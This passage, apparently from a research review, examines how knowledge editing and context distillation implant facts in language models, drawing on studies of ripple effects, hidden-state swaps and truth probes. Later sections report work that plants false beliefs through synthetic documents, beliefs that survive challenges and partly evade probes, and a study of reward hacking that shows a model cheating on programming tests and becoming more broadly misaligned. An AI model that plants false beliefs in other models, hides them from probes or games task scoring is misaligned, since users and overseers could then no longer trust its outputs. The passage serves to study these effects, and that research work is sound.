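The correlation between GradSim and correct spread reached 0.85 on RippleEdits, with ROME and MEMIT applied to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. The data formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think are successful and failed edits, so part of the correlation may reflect whether the edit worked. They also note that they haven't shown that gradient similarity causes correct spread.

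GradSim helps explain why edits spread to the wrong facts, because gradients don't reflect the logical relations between statements. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. When prompted for the language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria", whose gradient was closer to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Models also repeated the edited object in work by He and colleagues and by Shi, who found that this made up 25% to 56% of the errors after fine-tuning and CaKE. Gradient similarity between the Chinese and English versions of a fact was close to zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

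Later work has qualified this account. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured how much edits disturbed facts in other domains, using five editing methods and three models. GradSim's rank correlation with the size of the disturbance was between 0.31 and 0.69. The similarity between the hidden states of the edited fact and the other fact at a single middle layer correlated more strongly, at 0.70 to 0.92, and took less compute. Disturbance here means any change in an answer, whether or not the answer should have changed.

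Huang and colleagues also found correlations, but they measured correct spread (wanted changes to related facts) separately from damage (unwanted changes to facts that should stay the same). For most methods, facts whose parameters had tended to move together showed more correct spread, but this tendency was less closely linked to damage. Damage rose with the similarity between the keys of the edited fact and the keys of facts that should stay the same, and it was highest where many such facts lay close together. Very similar keys could also reduce correct spread when the related facts needed different new answers, as when one edit should lead to "Italy" for the tower's country and "Tiber" for its river.

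### What this predicts for distillation

Context distillation can change the model at more than one layer and for more than one key. If the transfer set contains "Adam Jacobson kept his savings in dollars", the difference between the teacher's and student's predictions at "dollars" sends a gradient back through every trainable layer and, through attention, to the earlier tokens. Training also keeps changing the weights after the student can produce the birthplace, until it predicts "dollars" as well, which should help with the stalled spread that Dai and colleagues observed.

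But the student can also reach a low loss by linking Jacobson's name directly to dollars, which wouldn't help it answer other questions about his native country. A transfer set that always names Jacobson gives the student little practice with questions that identify him only by his years in South Korea and his retirement in China.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of these people, they added text about two-step connections, such as the birthday of a person's friend. With the best mix of text, the small model answered 76% of held-out two-step questions about people from the added text. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, it answered 1%, although it recalled 82% of the single facts about them. Text that always named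 the bridge entity (the friend, in this example) helped with two-step questions only when the training data also included text that left it out. If this carries over to distillation, a transfer set should include sentences like the one about dollars, which rely on the birthplace without stating it.

Supplying the consequences of an edit works for rank-one methods. *ChainEdit* uses logical rules to derive facts that follow from an edit and writes them in as further edits. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, logical generalization rose from 18.6% to 58.7%. The combined score for the two forms of compositionality, which the rules mostly didn't target, rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%.

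Gao and colleagues' distilled students only partly fit this pattern. Practice on multi-step questions helped them a lot, but they could also combine facts learned separately, which direct links alone would not allow. Shi's self-distilled models, with only about five multi-step practice questions per edit, gained just 4 to 8 points over fine-tuning. The amount and variety of practice may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, but the models and scoring also differed.

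Shi also tried to copy the teacher's internal state instead of its answers. Training the student to match the teacher's state at the phrase for the bridge entity, with the new fact in the teacher's prompt, gave 25% to 32%, about the same as fine-tuning. A prompted model may use attention at other positions to get the answer from the stated fact, in which case the state at that phrase would contain little of what the student needs.

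## Whether a distilled fact is stored and retrieved like a fact in the prompt

A distilled student and its prompted teacher have to retrieve a fact differently, though they may process it the same way afterward. When the prompt contains "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S.", the teacher can use attention to copy the birthplace from that sentence. The student's input doesn't include the sentence, so the birthplace has to come from its weights.

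*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which presents a faster alternative to context distillation, counts a text $c$ as internalized when the model is "behaving as if c were provided in context". A model could meet this definition with any internal process, so studying the process requires comparing the hidden states of the distilled model with those of the original model given the fact in its prompt. Each token in a question about Jacobson starts with the same vector in both models, assuming training left the token vectors alone. Distillation makes the two models' predictions after the last layer similar, at least on questions like those in the transfer set, but the loss doesn't constrain the layers in between.

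### Three hypotheses

The recreated-state hypothesis is that distillation changes the weights so that the student's hidden states in those middle layers are roughly the ones the prompt would have caused. Later layers would then process the fact as though it were in the prompt.

Under the stored-fact hypothesis, the student learns Jacobson's birthplace the same way it learned other facts in pretraining. MLPs add the birthplace to the vector at the last token of the name, and attention extracts it from there when a question requires it.

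The separate-answers hypothesis is that the student learned answers such as "the U.S." and "dollars" independently, and that no single piece of information in the student corresponds to the birthplace.

These hypotheses lead to different predictions:

| Test | Recreated state | Stored fact | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed questions ("Which famous iron tower stands in Rome?") | About as good as the teacher | Poor, unless the transfer set includes the reversed fact | Poor, unless the transfer set includes the reversed fact |
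| Multi-hop questions | About as good as the teacher | Better if the question names the subject or the model writes out the steps | Good only for practiced connections |
| Unseen phrasings | Good wherever the teacher is good | Good if the phrasing triggers retrieval | Worse the further the phrasing is from the transfer set |
| Swaps of hidden states | Teacher and student states are interchangeable in the middle layers | The student's state at the subject carries the fact to another model, and the teacher's doesn't | A moved state changes only practiced answers |

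A student could also combine these, for example by storing the birthplace at Jacobson's name and separately linking the name to dollars.

### Where a model reads a fact in its prompt

The last row of the table relies on a difference between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tested where a model holds information from a fact in the prompt. One run used the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", and a second replaced Pepper with Rocky. In each run, Jumle measured which name the model preferred after "Your dog's name is". Jumle then copied hidden states from the Pepper run into the Rocky run at one token, in either a single layer or five neighboring layers, and measured how much of the difference between the runs this recovered.

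Copying the state at the name recovered all of it (1.00) except in the late layers, while copying the state at "dog" in the question recovered none (0.00) in any layer. "Dog" comes after the name, so attention could have brought "Pepper" there, but it had not. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B gave the same result.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Jumle also blocked the last token's attention to particular words. Blocking attention to "dog" had no effect, while blocking it to the name removed 59% of the prompt's benefit, but only when the block covered the last five layers. The rest of the benefit came through other tokens.

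Geva and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for facts in the weights, where the subject's vector comes to encode the subject's attributes before the model reads any question about them. A student that stored the fact in this ordinary way would therefore have the birthplace at "Jacobson" when answering a simple question. In a student that exactly recreated the teacher's states, the birthplace would be absent there and would first appear elsewhere, probably near the end of the question.

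The evidence for this contrast comes from seven facts, two small models and questions that need only one step. A multi-hop question may work differently, because the teacher must retrieve "the U.S." early enough to use it in the second lookup. Jumle also notes that the state at "dog" may contain a pointer to the position of the name rather than the name itself.

The two routes could still meet in the later layers. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) describes "memory heads", attention heads that retrieve stored facts, and "context heads", which retrieve information from the prompt. The most influential heads often do both. If such a head takes "the U.S." from Jacobson's name in the student and from the prompt's sentence in the teacher, the two models would process the fact the same way from that point on. *Rewired or Gated?* also found that instruction tuning changes how strongly these heads act but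 not which ones are most influential. Distillation might also reuse the same heads, although learning a fact is a different task from learning to follow instructions.

### What a fact in the weights needs to be retrieved

A fact in the weights can also be present and still be out of reach. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two by training models in two stages. In the first stage, one copy of Pythia-410M, a small language model, learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries from plain statements. Another copy learned the same capitals from statements and four other forms, such as "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all as statements of the form "The capital of X is Y". Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the new capitals with several kinds of prompt, averaging over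 eight training runs:

| Prompt | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both models scored equally well on the new capitals by the first measure. The model trained only on statements almost never produced them after a colon, and four times as much training on the new facts left its score on the list form ("- Capital of X:") at zero. Changing the end of that prompt from a colon to "is" raised the score to 94.8%. The first stage helped even when it paired every country with the wrong capital. The average score on the two colon prompts was then 68.1%, compared with 1.2% after training on statements alone.

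To find out what was missing, Jang and colleagues replaced the "context state", their name for the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Replacing the list prompt's context state with the one from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect.

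The replacement state also worked when it came from a prompt about a different country (95.1%) or a question about a currency (94.6%), so it can't have been supplying the capital. It seems to act as a general signal that lets the model retrieve an answer it already has. The answer probably comes from the country's name, where the needed information is present in both prompts. This fits the account by Geva and colleagues.

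The signal also matters while the model learns. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues trained on the same statements but shifted the context state toward the states that other forms produce, then removed the shift after training. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to calculate the shift, was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without a shift and 10.0% after training with a random one.

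A distilled student that fails on a new phrasing may therefore have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it with that phrasing. Poor scores on unseen phrasings are evidence that the student learned separate answers for different phrasings only if it can answer the same phrasing about other facts learned the same way. Such failures should be less common in larger models that can already handle many question formats. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on the list form without any special first stage. Jang and colleagues also used ordinary next-token training, so they didn't test whether distillation leaves the same gaps.

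For a similar reason, a failed multi-hop question doesn't show that the new fact is missing from the subject's hidden states. Dai and colleagues improved multi-hop answers by moving a subject's hidden state to another layer, and they also built this correction into training. Their training method pulls the subject's state in a middle layer toward its state in a deeper layer, where the new fact is available. This raised accuracy on chained facts in all four models they tried, nearly doubling it in Qwen2.5, and left recall intact.

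### A prompt as a rank-one change to the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt's effect on a token in a transformer block equals the effect of a rank-one change to one of the block's MLP matrices. This result makes prompting and rank-one editing seem much more similar than described above.

Let $x$ be the token that the block is processing, $A(x)$ the output of attention without the fact in the prompt, and $A(C,x)$ the output with it. The difference is

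$$\delta_x = A(C,x) - A(x)$$

The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. To get the effect of the prompt without the prompt, one needs a correction $M$ for which $(W + M)A(x) = WA(C,x)$, or

$$MA(x) = W\delta_x$$

Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

$$\Delta_x = \frac{(W\delta_x)\,A(x)^T}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta_x$ by $A(x)$ gives $W\delta_x$, as required, and $\Delta_x$ has rank one. In a real transformer, the output of attention also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the block needs a second correction that adds $\delta_x$ to its output. With both corrections in every block, the model gives exactly the same output without the prompt as with it. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two computations differed by about a millionth.

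The resemblance to ROME is real. Every rank-one solution to the equation for $M$ has the form

$$\frac{(W\delta_x)\,w^T}{w^T A(x)}$$

for some vector $w$. Dherin and colleagues choose $w = A(x)$, which gives the smallest correction. ROME solves the same kind of equation with the subject's key $k^*$ as the input and $v^* - Wk^*$ as the required change, and its choice of $w$ is $C^{-1}k^*$, where $C$ is the covariance of ordinary keys. Dherin and colleagues suggest that editing methods may be intervening on the mechanism that models use to adapt to their prompts.

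A rank-one matrix can reproduce any change in the output for a single nonzero input, whatever caused the change, so the algebra doesn't support such a strong reading. Dherin and colleagues point out that their theorem also holds for untrained weights and for other architectures, such as recurrent networks. The model never computes $\Delta_x$, because its attention layers produce the same result in a different way.

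More importantly, $\Delta_x$ depends on the token $x$, through both $A(x)$ and $\delta_x$. Suppose that vectors have two entries, $W$ is the identity, and a fact in the prompt affects the first of three tokens but not the others:

| Token | Attention output without the fact | Change the prompt causes |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobson | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| the | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| river | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

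The formula gives a separate correction for each token. For "Jacobson" it is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and for the other two it is zero. If the correction for "Jacobson" stays in the weights permanently, it also changes the output for "the" by $(0, 0.6)$. A different matrix, with $-0.75$ as its last entry instead of 0, serves both "Jacobson" and "the" correctly, but it changes the output for "river" by $(0, -0.75)$. No fixed matrix serves all three. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and so more room, but they also have to handle far more than a few thousand different inputs.

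A ROME edit adds one fixed matrix to one layer, and it applies to every token the model later processes. The effect of a prompt corresponds to a different matrix for each token in each layer, along with the additions to the residual stream. ROME also edits the MLP's second matrix, while the theorem concerns the first. So the theorem doesn't show that ROME is equivalent to prompting, or give any reason to expect the same ripple effects from both. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result, still with rank-one updates, and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

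### Building the prompt's effect into fixed weights

One can still look for the fixed matrix that fits many tokens best. Given examples with attention outputs $a_i$ and changes $\delta_i$, the least-squares solution is

$$\Delta = \left(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^T\right)\left(\sum_i a_i a_i^T\right)^{-1}$$

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied this formula to Gemma 3 1B. They ran the model on the same text with and without a prompt, recorded how the attention outputs differed, and changed the weights layer by layer to compensate. Unlike distillation, this method uses the prompted model's internal states as its target, so it tries fairly directly to recreate them.

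For simple instructions it worked perfectly. With ten examples, the changed model learned to add or multiply the numbers it received, with 100% accuracy and no instruction. To test new facts, Mazzawi and colleagues used made-up dictionaries that pair keys with values. The prompted model always found the right value. The changed model did so less reliably, and much less reliably when the test questions had a different wording from the ones used to calculate the change:

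| Entries in the dictionary | Same wordings | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and think that better regularization could help. Jumle offers a more general reason why facts are harder than instructions. An instruction to add numbers has much the same effect on every input, but a fact matters only for some questions, and attention computes its effect separately for each one. A fixed shift in the hidden states averages over these effects and loses whatever varies between questions.

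Jumle tested this by storing the average shift that a sentence causes in late layers and adding it back in a later conversation. The model properly used facts stored this way, such as "My dog's name is Pepper", in at most 15% of replies, compared with at least 96% when the sentence was in the prompt. Adding the shift at higher strength made the model write "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The stored shift contained little more than the word to say, which was readable only in about the last sixth of the layers.

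A distilled student can avoid this limit because its weights can respond to each question differently. But it has to learn from the transfer set which questions require Jacobson's birthplace, while the prompted teacher works this out when it reads the question. A student could in principle come close to the teacher's states on every question, but the mathematics doesn't show that training on a limited set of answers produces such a student.

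### The argument from ripple effects

If a distilled model handles the consequences of a fact as the prompted model does, one might infer that the two also work alike inside. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The distilled model answers questions related to the new fact as the prompted model does.
2. If two models succeed and fail on the same questions, they probably use the same mechanism.
3. So the distilled model uses the fact by the same mechanism as the prompted model.

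The first premise is only partly true. Students usually recover some but not all of the prompt's benefit, though in a few tests they come very close. Even equal average scores wouldn't establish the premise, because testing it requires comparing the student's and teacher's results question by question. If each answers 70% of the questions correctly, the share they both get right could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. If their successes were unrelated, they would still both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the questions.

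A distilled fact also needs to hold when the model is given the original prompt again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, distilled prompts into student models in 14 setups and then gave the students the original prompt. In eight setups, this lowered accuracy, and the students got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the prompt. In the other six, the prompt still helped or made little difference. The usual loss trains the student only without the prompt, so its behavior with the prompt can drift.

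This shows that a student can match the teacher in one situation without being equivalent to it. It is weaker evidence about the three hypotheses. Even a student that had recreated the prompt's effect exactly might do worse when given the prompt, because the effect would then come from both the weights and the prompt. The tests also didn't involve new facts, since the prompts contained instructions, hints for games and advice on solving math problems.

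The second premise is even weaker. Distillation trains the model to answer as the prompted model does, so the two would give similar answers to questions close to the transfer set under all three hypotheses. Both models may also fail in similar ways because they lack some other fact that the questions require.

Different mechanisms can also produce identical outputs. In the theorem by Dherin and colleagues, for example, a model that attends to a prompt gives the same answer as a model with suitably altered weights for each token, but the two compute it differently. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) looked for a link between outputs and internal features in image classifiers. Training a student on its teacher's outputs sometimes made their features more alike, but in other settings the features were often less alike than in the baseline. Those networks began with different random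 weights, whereas a context-distilled student begins as an exact copy of its teacher. Starting from the same weights makes shared processing more likely, but this is also true of ordinary fine-tuning.

The argument needs a comparison group, such as a third model that learns about Jacobson by fine-tuning on the same texts. If this model's mistakes resemble the prompted teacher's as closely as the distilled student's do, the student's resemblance to the teacher gives no special support to the recreated-state hypothesis. Unusual mistakes shared by the teacher and student would be better evidence. For example, a teacher that has read about Jacobson's years in South Korea might wrongly conclude that he spoke Korean at school. The student would probably share some of the teacher's reasoning if it made the same mistake, the fine-tuned model didn't, and no text in the transfer set mentioned his schooling.

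Even then, the conclusion could cover only the later processing, since the student has no prompt to read from.

Behavioral evidence counts against the purest form of the separate-answers hypothesis. Gao and colleagues' student models could combine new facts that they had practiced separately. Padmanabhan and colleagues got most of distillation's benefit from text about unrelated things, as long as the new entity's name came first, which suggests that the name alone had come to trigger recall of information from the definition. Both results are consistent with either a fact stored at the subject or a recreated state. Reversed questions would better distinguish these two explanations. If every training text named the Eiffel Tower before Rome, and the student model could still say which iron tower stands in Rome, an ordinary stored fact would not easily explain the result.

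### An experiment that would decide

No published study seems to have compared the activations of a distilled student with those of its prompted teacher on new facts. Wang and colleagues come closest, with a case study that compared a student's hidden states with and without the prompt. The states were much more alike after they added a loss term that keeps the student's predictions stable when the prompt is added back. But they compared the student with itself, not with its teacher, and used other kinds of prompts. Shi trained students to match the teacher's state at one phrase. This helped little, and it doesn't show what ordinary distillation does to that state.

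Existing methods could directly test whether a distilled fact is stored and retrieved like a fact in the prompt. *Representational Inertia* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can still process activations from the middle layers of the models they came from. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined early layers of one version of a model to late layers of another and confirmed that the combinations still worked without an adapter. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), two models start from the same weights and learn about the same invented people, but one also learns contradictory biographies. Moving activations between the two models shows where the conflict arises.

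A test for distillation could use the same design. Two students would start from the same weights. One would learn by distillation that Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S., and the other that he was born in Japan. The teacher for each would be the original model with a sentence stating the corresponding fact in its prompt. The students' prompts would replace that sentence with one of equal length about somebody else, so that the question occupies the same position in every run.

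The researchers would then copy the hidden state at the last token of "Jacobson" from the U.S. student into the Japan student, one layer at a time. If the student stores the fact at the subject like an ordinary fact, its answers should switch from Japan to the U.S. and from yen to dollars. Its answers about consequences that the transfer set never mentioned, such as the anthem Jacobson learned at school, should also switch. If the student has instead learned a separate answer to each question, only the answers it was trained on should switch. If Jumle's result holds for these facts, copying the same token's state from the prompted teacher should have little effect on answers to simple questions.

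Next, the researchers would copy states at the last token of the question. If distillation recreates the prompt's effect, copying the U.S. teacher's middle-layer states into the Japan student should make the student answer "the U.S.". Copying the student's states into the teacher should make the teacher answer "Japan", once the researchers block it from attending again to the sentence in its prompt. Swaps in the last few layers would not test this, because by then the state contains the word the model is about to write, however it got there.

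Measuring how similar the states are without swapping them could mislead. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), training models on synthetic documents about an invented fact changed their activations even on unrelated web text, and the average change encoded the fact. A comparison would have to subtract this average change before looking for changes that depend on the question.

A failed swap could also mean that training had made the two models' states incompatible in general. To rule this out, the researchers would make the same swaps for facts both models learned in pretraining, such as Albert Einstein's birthplace. If those swaps transfer the old fact but the swaps for Jacobson don't transfer the new one, the two models must handle the new fact differently.

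## Whether the model treats an implanted fact as true

A model can use a fact without treating it as true. If a user asks for a story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model may have the characters cross the Tiber to reach it, then answer "Paris" when the user asks where the tower really is. Propagation tests can't show whether a model accepts a fact or only uses it as a premise. When Cohen and colleagues stated edits in the prompt, they began with "Imagine that", which presents the edit as a supposition.

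In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues study "belief depth", the degree to which a model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in pretraining. They check whether the model applies the fact in distant inferences, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for known truths.

### Three ways to implant 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts by how strongly each one conflicts with what the model already knows:

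| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's training text ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Event after the model's training text ends | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 |

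"The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would count as egregious. Adam Jacobson's birthplace is closest to the last grade, because nothing in the model's training contradicts it.

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The one for Kansas gives the vote margin, explains the turnout and mentions the six-week abortion ban that followed. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the description into a separate edit.

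The third method was synthetic document finetuning. A Claude model read the description, planned news articles, textbook chapters and other kinds of documents, then wrote and revised them. Llama trained on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The training used LoRA corrections and the usual next-token loss.

### Code, causal questions and estimates

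One of the egregious false facts is that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model would use it, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hotter ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous replies.

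Prompted and document-trained models used most of the facts in all three kinds of task, although they used egregious facts less successfully in practical tasks such as coding. The false law of gravity even changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The results for recent events are weaker evidence, because the unedited model also tended to favor the false versions. The true events were surprising, so a world in which they never happened seemed more plausible.

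For direct questions, training on 40,000 paraphrases of the description worked about as well as training on varied documents, but it worked much less well for distant inferences.

Models edited with AlphaEdit often picked up one part of a story and failed to use the rest, but the test suits the method badly because each AlphaEdit edit links one subject to one object. The model can't connect "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" with the rest of the story because the sentence doesn't identify the amendment. Naming the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment in full solves that problem but creates another, because the key (the vector at the subject's last token) then also encodes the surrounding words. Compact phrasings worked best, but adding more rewrites of each claim didn't consistently help. The paper's appendix describes changing the first of an MLP's two matrices, whereas AlphaEdit as published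 changes the second. This may only be an error in the description.

The comparison therefore shows that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting a detailed story, but it gives little evidence about how firmly a model holds a one-sentence fact such as the tower's location. Low rank alone doesn't explain AlphaEdit's poor result, since document training also worked with rank-one LoRA corrections when the model went through the documents ten times instead of once.

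### Challenges to the new fact

Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then correctly said that the Kansas amendment had failed. The document-trained model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%, and also mentioned the six-week ban.

Two further challenges gave similar results. In one, the model had to find the error in a text that stated the false fact. In the other, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Egregious facts were again the exception. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

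These challenges partly measure which source of information a model relies on. The prompted model still has the true account in its weights, and an instruction to disregard recent teaching favors that account over the prompt. Even so, the results rule out the explanation that the document-trained model was merely pretending, because it behaved differently from an untrained model told to pretend that a fact was true. The untrained model did well on direct questions but badly once the researchers asked it to examine its own reasoning.

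Longer reasoning didn't undo document training either. In tests on six facts with Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its replies. In Gao and colleagues' tests, however, the same model dropped most facts installed with ROME or AlphaEdit once it reasoned before answering.

### Reminders of the old answer

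A mere mention of the old answer can be enough to undo an edit, a failure that Xie and colleagues call superficial editing. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer after three kinds of prefix, although every method had a perfect score on the direct question:

| Method | Encyclopedia summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question that names the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
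| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues chose the test cases to expose this weakness, so the rates are useful mainly for comparing methods. Fine-tuning also failed often, so the problem isn't limited to locate-and-edit methods. Part of the cause is that later attention layers bring back the old answer, but the prefix also weakened the new answer in the early layers, at the subject's last token.

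CHED, the benchmark by Park and colleagues, uses more natural reminders. MEMIT's success rate with Llama 3 8B fell from 90.9% to 46.4% when the preceding sentence contained the old answer, and rose to 93.6% when it contained the new one. A reply fails if it mentions the old answer at all. In a separate comparison, where the sentence contained a word linked to the old answer, MEMIT's success rate was 86.5% when the sentence was plain text before the prompt and 73.9% when it was a message from the user.

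Part of this weakness comes from MEMIT calculating its value vectors with neutral openings such as "The" and "Because". Park and colleagues instead used openings that name the subject, the old answer and the new one, and penalized differences between the resulting hidden states. This raised the success rate from 72.7% to 83.1% after sentences with a linked word, but the rate reached only 55.4% after sentences with the old answer.

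A sentence that mentions the iPhone gives a model no reason to doubt the implanted fact that Tim Cook works for Amazon. If the model returns to its original answer after such a sentence, that looks more like competition between two associations than a judgment that the new fact is false. Models also revert on one-sentence facts, where AlphaEdit works far better than it does on detailed stories.

### What truth probes find

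A truth probe looks for acceptance in the model's activations. It is a simple classifier that takes the hidden state $h$ at the end of a statement and calculates

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training on true and false statements sets the direction $w$ and the offset $b$.

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on 200 statements that put things in the right or wrong category, such as calling an airline a company or a plant. They applied it to the implanted facts and counted a success only if the probe classified the false version as true and the original as false. Both prompting and document training usually passed this test, except on the most egregious facts.

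The adversarial probe is a harder test because it searches for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 subjects they had not changed. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe identified most of the falsehoods, but it failed on all the document-trained facts about events after the model's training cutoff and on three of the five about earlier events.

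A probe that separates two groups of statements may respond to something other than truth. When Slocum and colleagues broke the adversarial direction into more interpretable parts, some parts responded to false claims or hypothetical scenarios, and others to how normal or surprising something was. Their synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have partly detected the documents' style.

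The standard probe, by contrast, may be too easy to pass. Prompted facts passed it even though models readily dropped them when challenged. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that such probes respond to the preceding sentences, even ones that should not affect whether a statement is true. A probe may therefore measure whether a statement is true according to the text so far. This fits another result in *Believe It or Not*, where an instruction to scrutinize beliefs lowered the probe's readings more for prompted facts than for document-trained ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

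A probe might label the original fact, "350°F", as false even though a document-trained model still has that fact in its weights. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns against concluding that a model has lost a fact when the probe was trained only where the model answers truthfully. In such training data, the correct answer is always the one the model is about to give, so the probe can learn to detect either correctness or the model's upcoming answer.

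Behavioral tests also leave doubts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking a belief after document training requires the same methods as checking any other belief, so role-play and context create the same uncertainty.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that a model could pass behavioral tests for an implanted belief without the belief preventing the misbehavior it was meant to prevent. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. The model expressed the new view, applied it in related contexts and defended it in debate. The researchers then trained it on programming tasks that it could cheat on, which tends to make models misbehave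 in other ways too. Stating in the prompt during this training that the cheating is acceptable prevents the wider misbehavior, but training on the documents beforehand did not. Across training runs, models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given neither the documents nor the statement.

This belief is a value judgment, and it had to override an existing link between cheating and bad behavior. Documents that linked reward hacking to new ethical stances did shape what the model learned later. The result may not extend to a fact about Adam Jacobson, but it shows that a statement can have different effects in the weights than in the prompt, even when the model appears to accept it in both cases.

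### From synthetic documents to distillation

*Believe It or Not* doesn't include context distillation, but it does include a closely related method, synthetic document finetuning. Both methods train on the output of a model that has the fact in its prompt. If a copy of the student from before training wrote the documents, ordinary training on them would be off-policy context distillation with forward KL, except that the target at each position would be one sampled token instead of the full distribution. The training signal would be the same on average but noisier, as with fine-tuning on a teacher's own answers.

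A different model usually writes the documents and is told to present the fact as established, which affects how firmly the student learns it. A prompted teacher that assigns a probability of 90% to Rome and 10% to Paris trains its student toward the same split, while documents that name Rome every time train the student toward 100%.

Slocum and colleagues also used far more text. They usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents before a model adopted a false fact, while Padmanabhan and colleagues distilled each definition with five short continuations. The format of the text matters less. Synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of them, but less well when it trained only on the replies, which is how distillation usually works. These results make it plausible that distillation on a large and varied transfer set could produce a firmly held fact,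 but they don't show that distillation as researchers normally practice it does so.

There is also reason to expect the opposite, because a prompted model drops a false fact fairly easily and distillation trains the student to copy the prompted model. If the transfer set includes a user who insists that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the teacher gives in, the student learns to give in too. If the transfer set contains no challenges, the loss doesn't specify how the student should respond to one. The student might then hold to the fact, as a document-trained model does, or go back to what it learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues' distilled models retracted false facts much less often when the teacher's prompt had included a story explaining the change, which suggests that a student holds to a fact more firmly if its teacher did.

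A teacher that only pretends to believe a fact could be worse at implanting it than one that doubts it. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer accepted the facts. Labeling the training documents as false, without an instruction to pretend, had little effect on whether the model accepted the facts, except for egregious ones. The researchers suggest that the instruction to pretend let the model learn the answers as part of a role.

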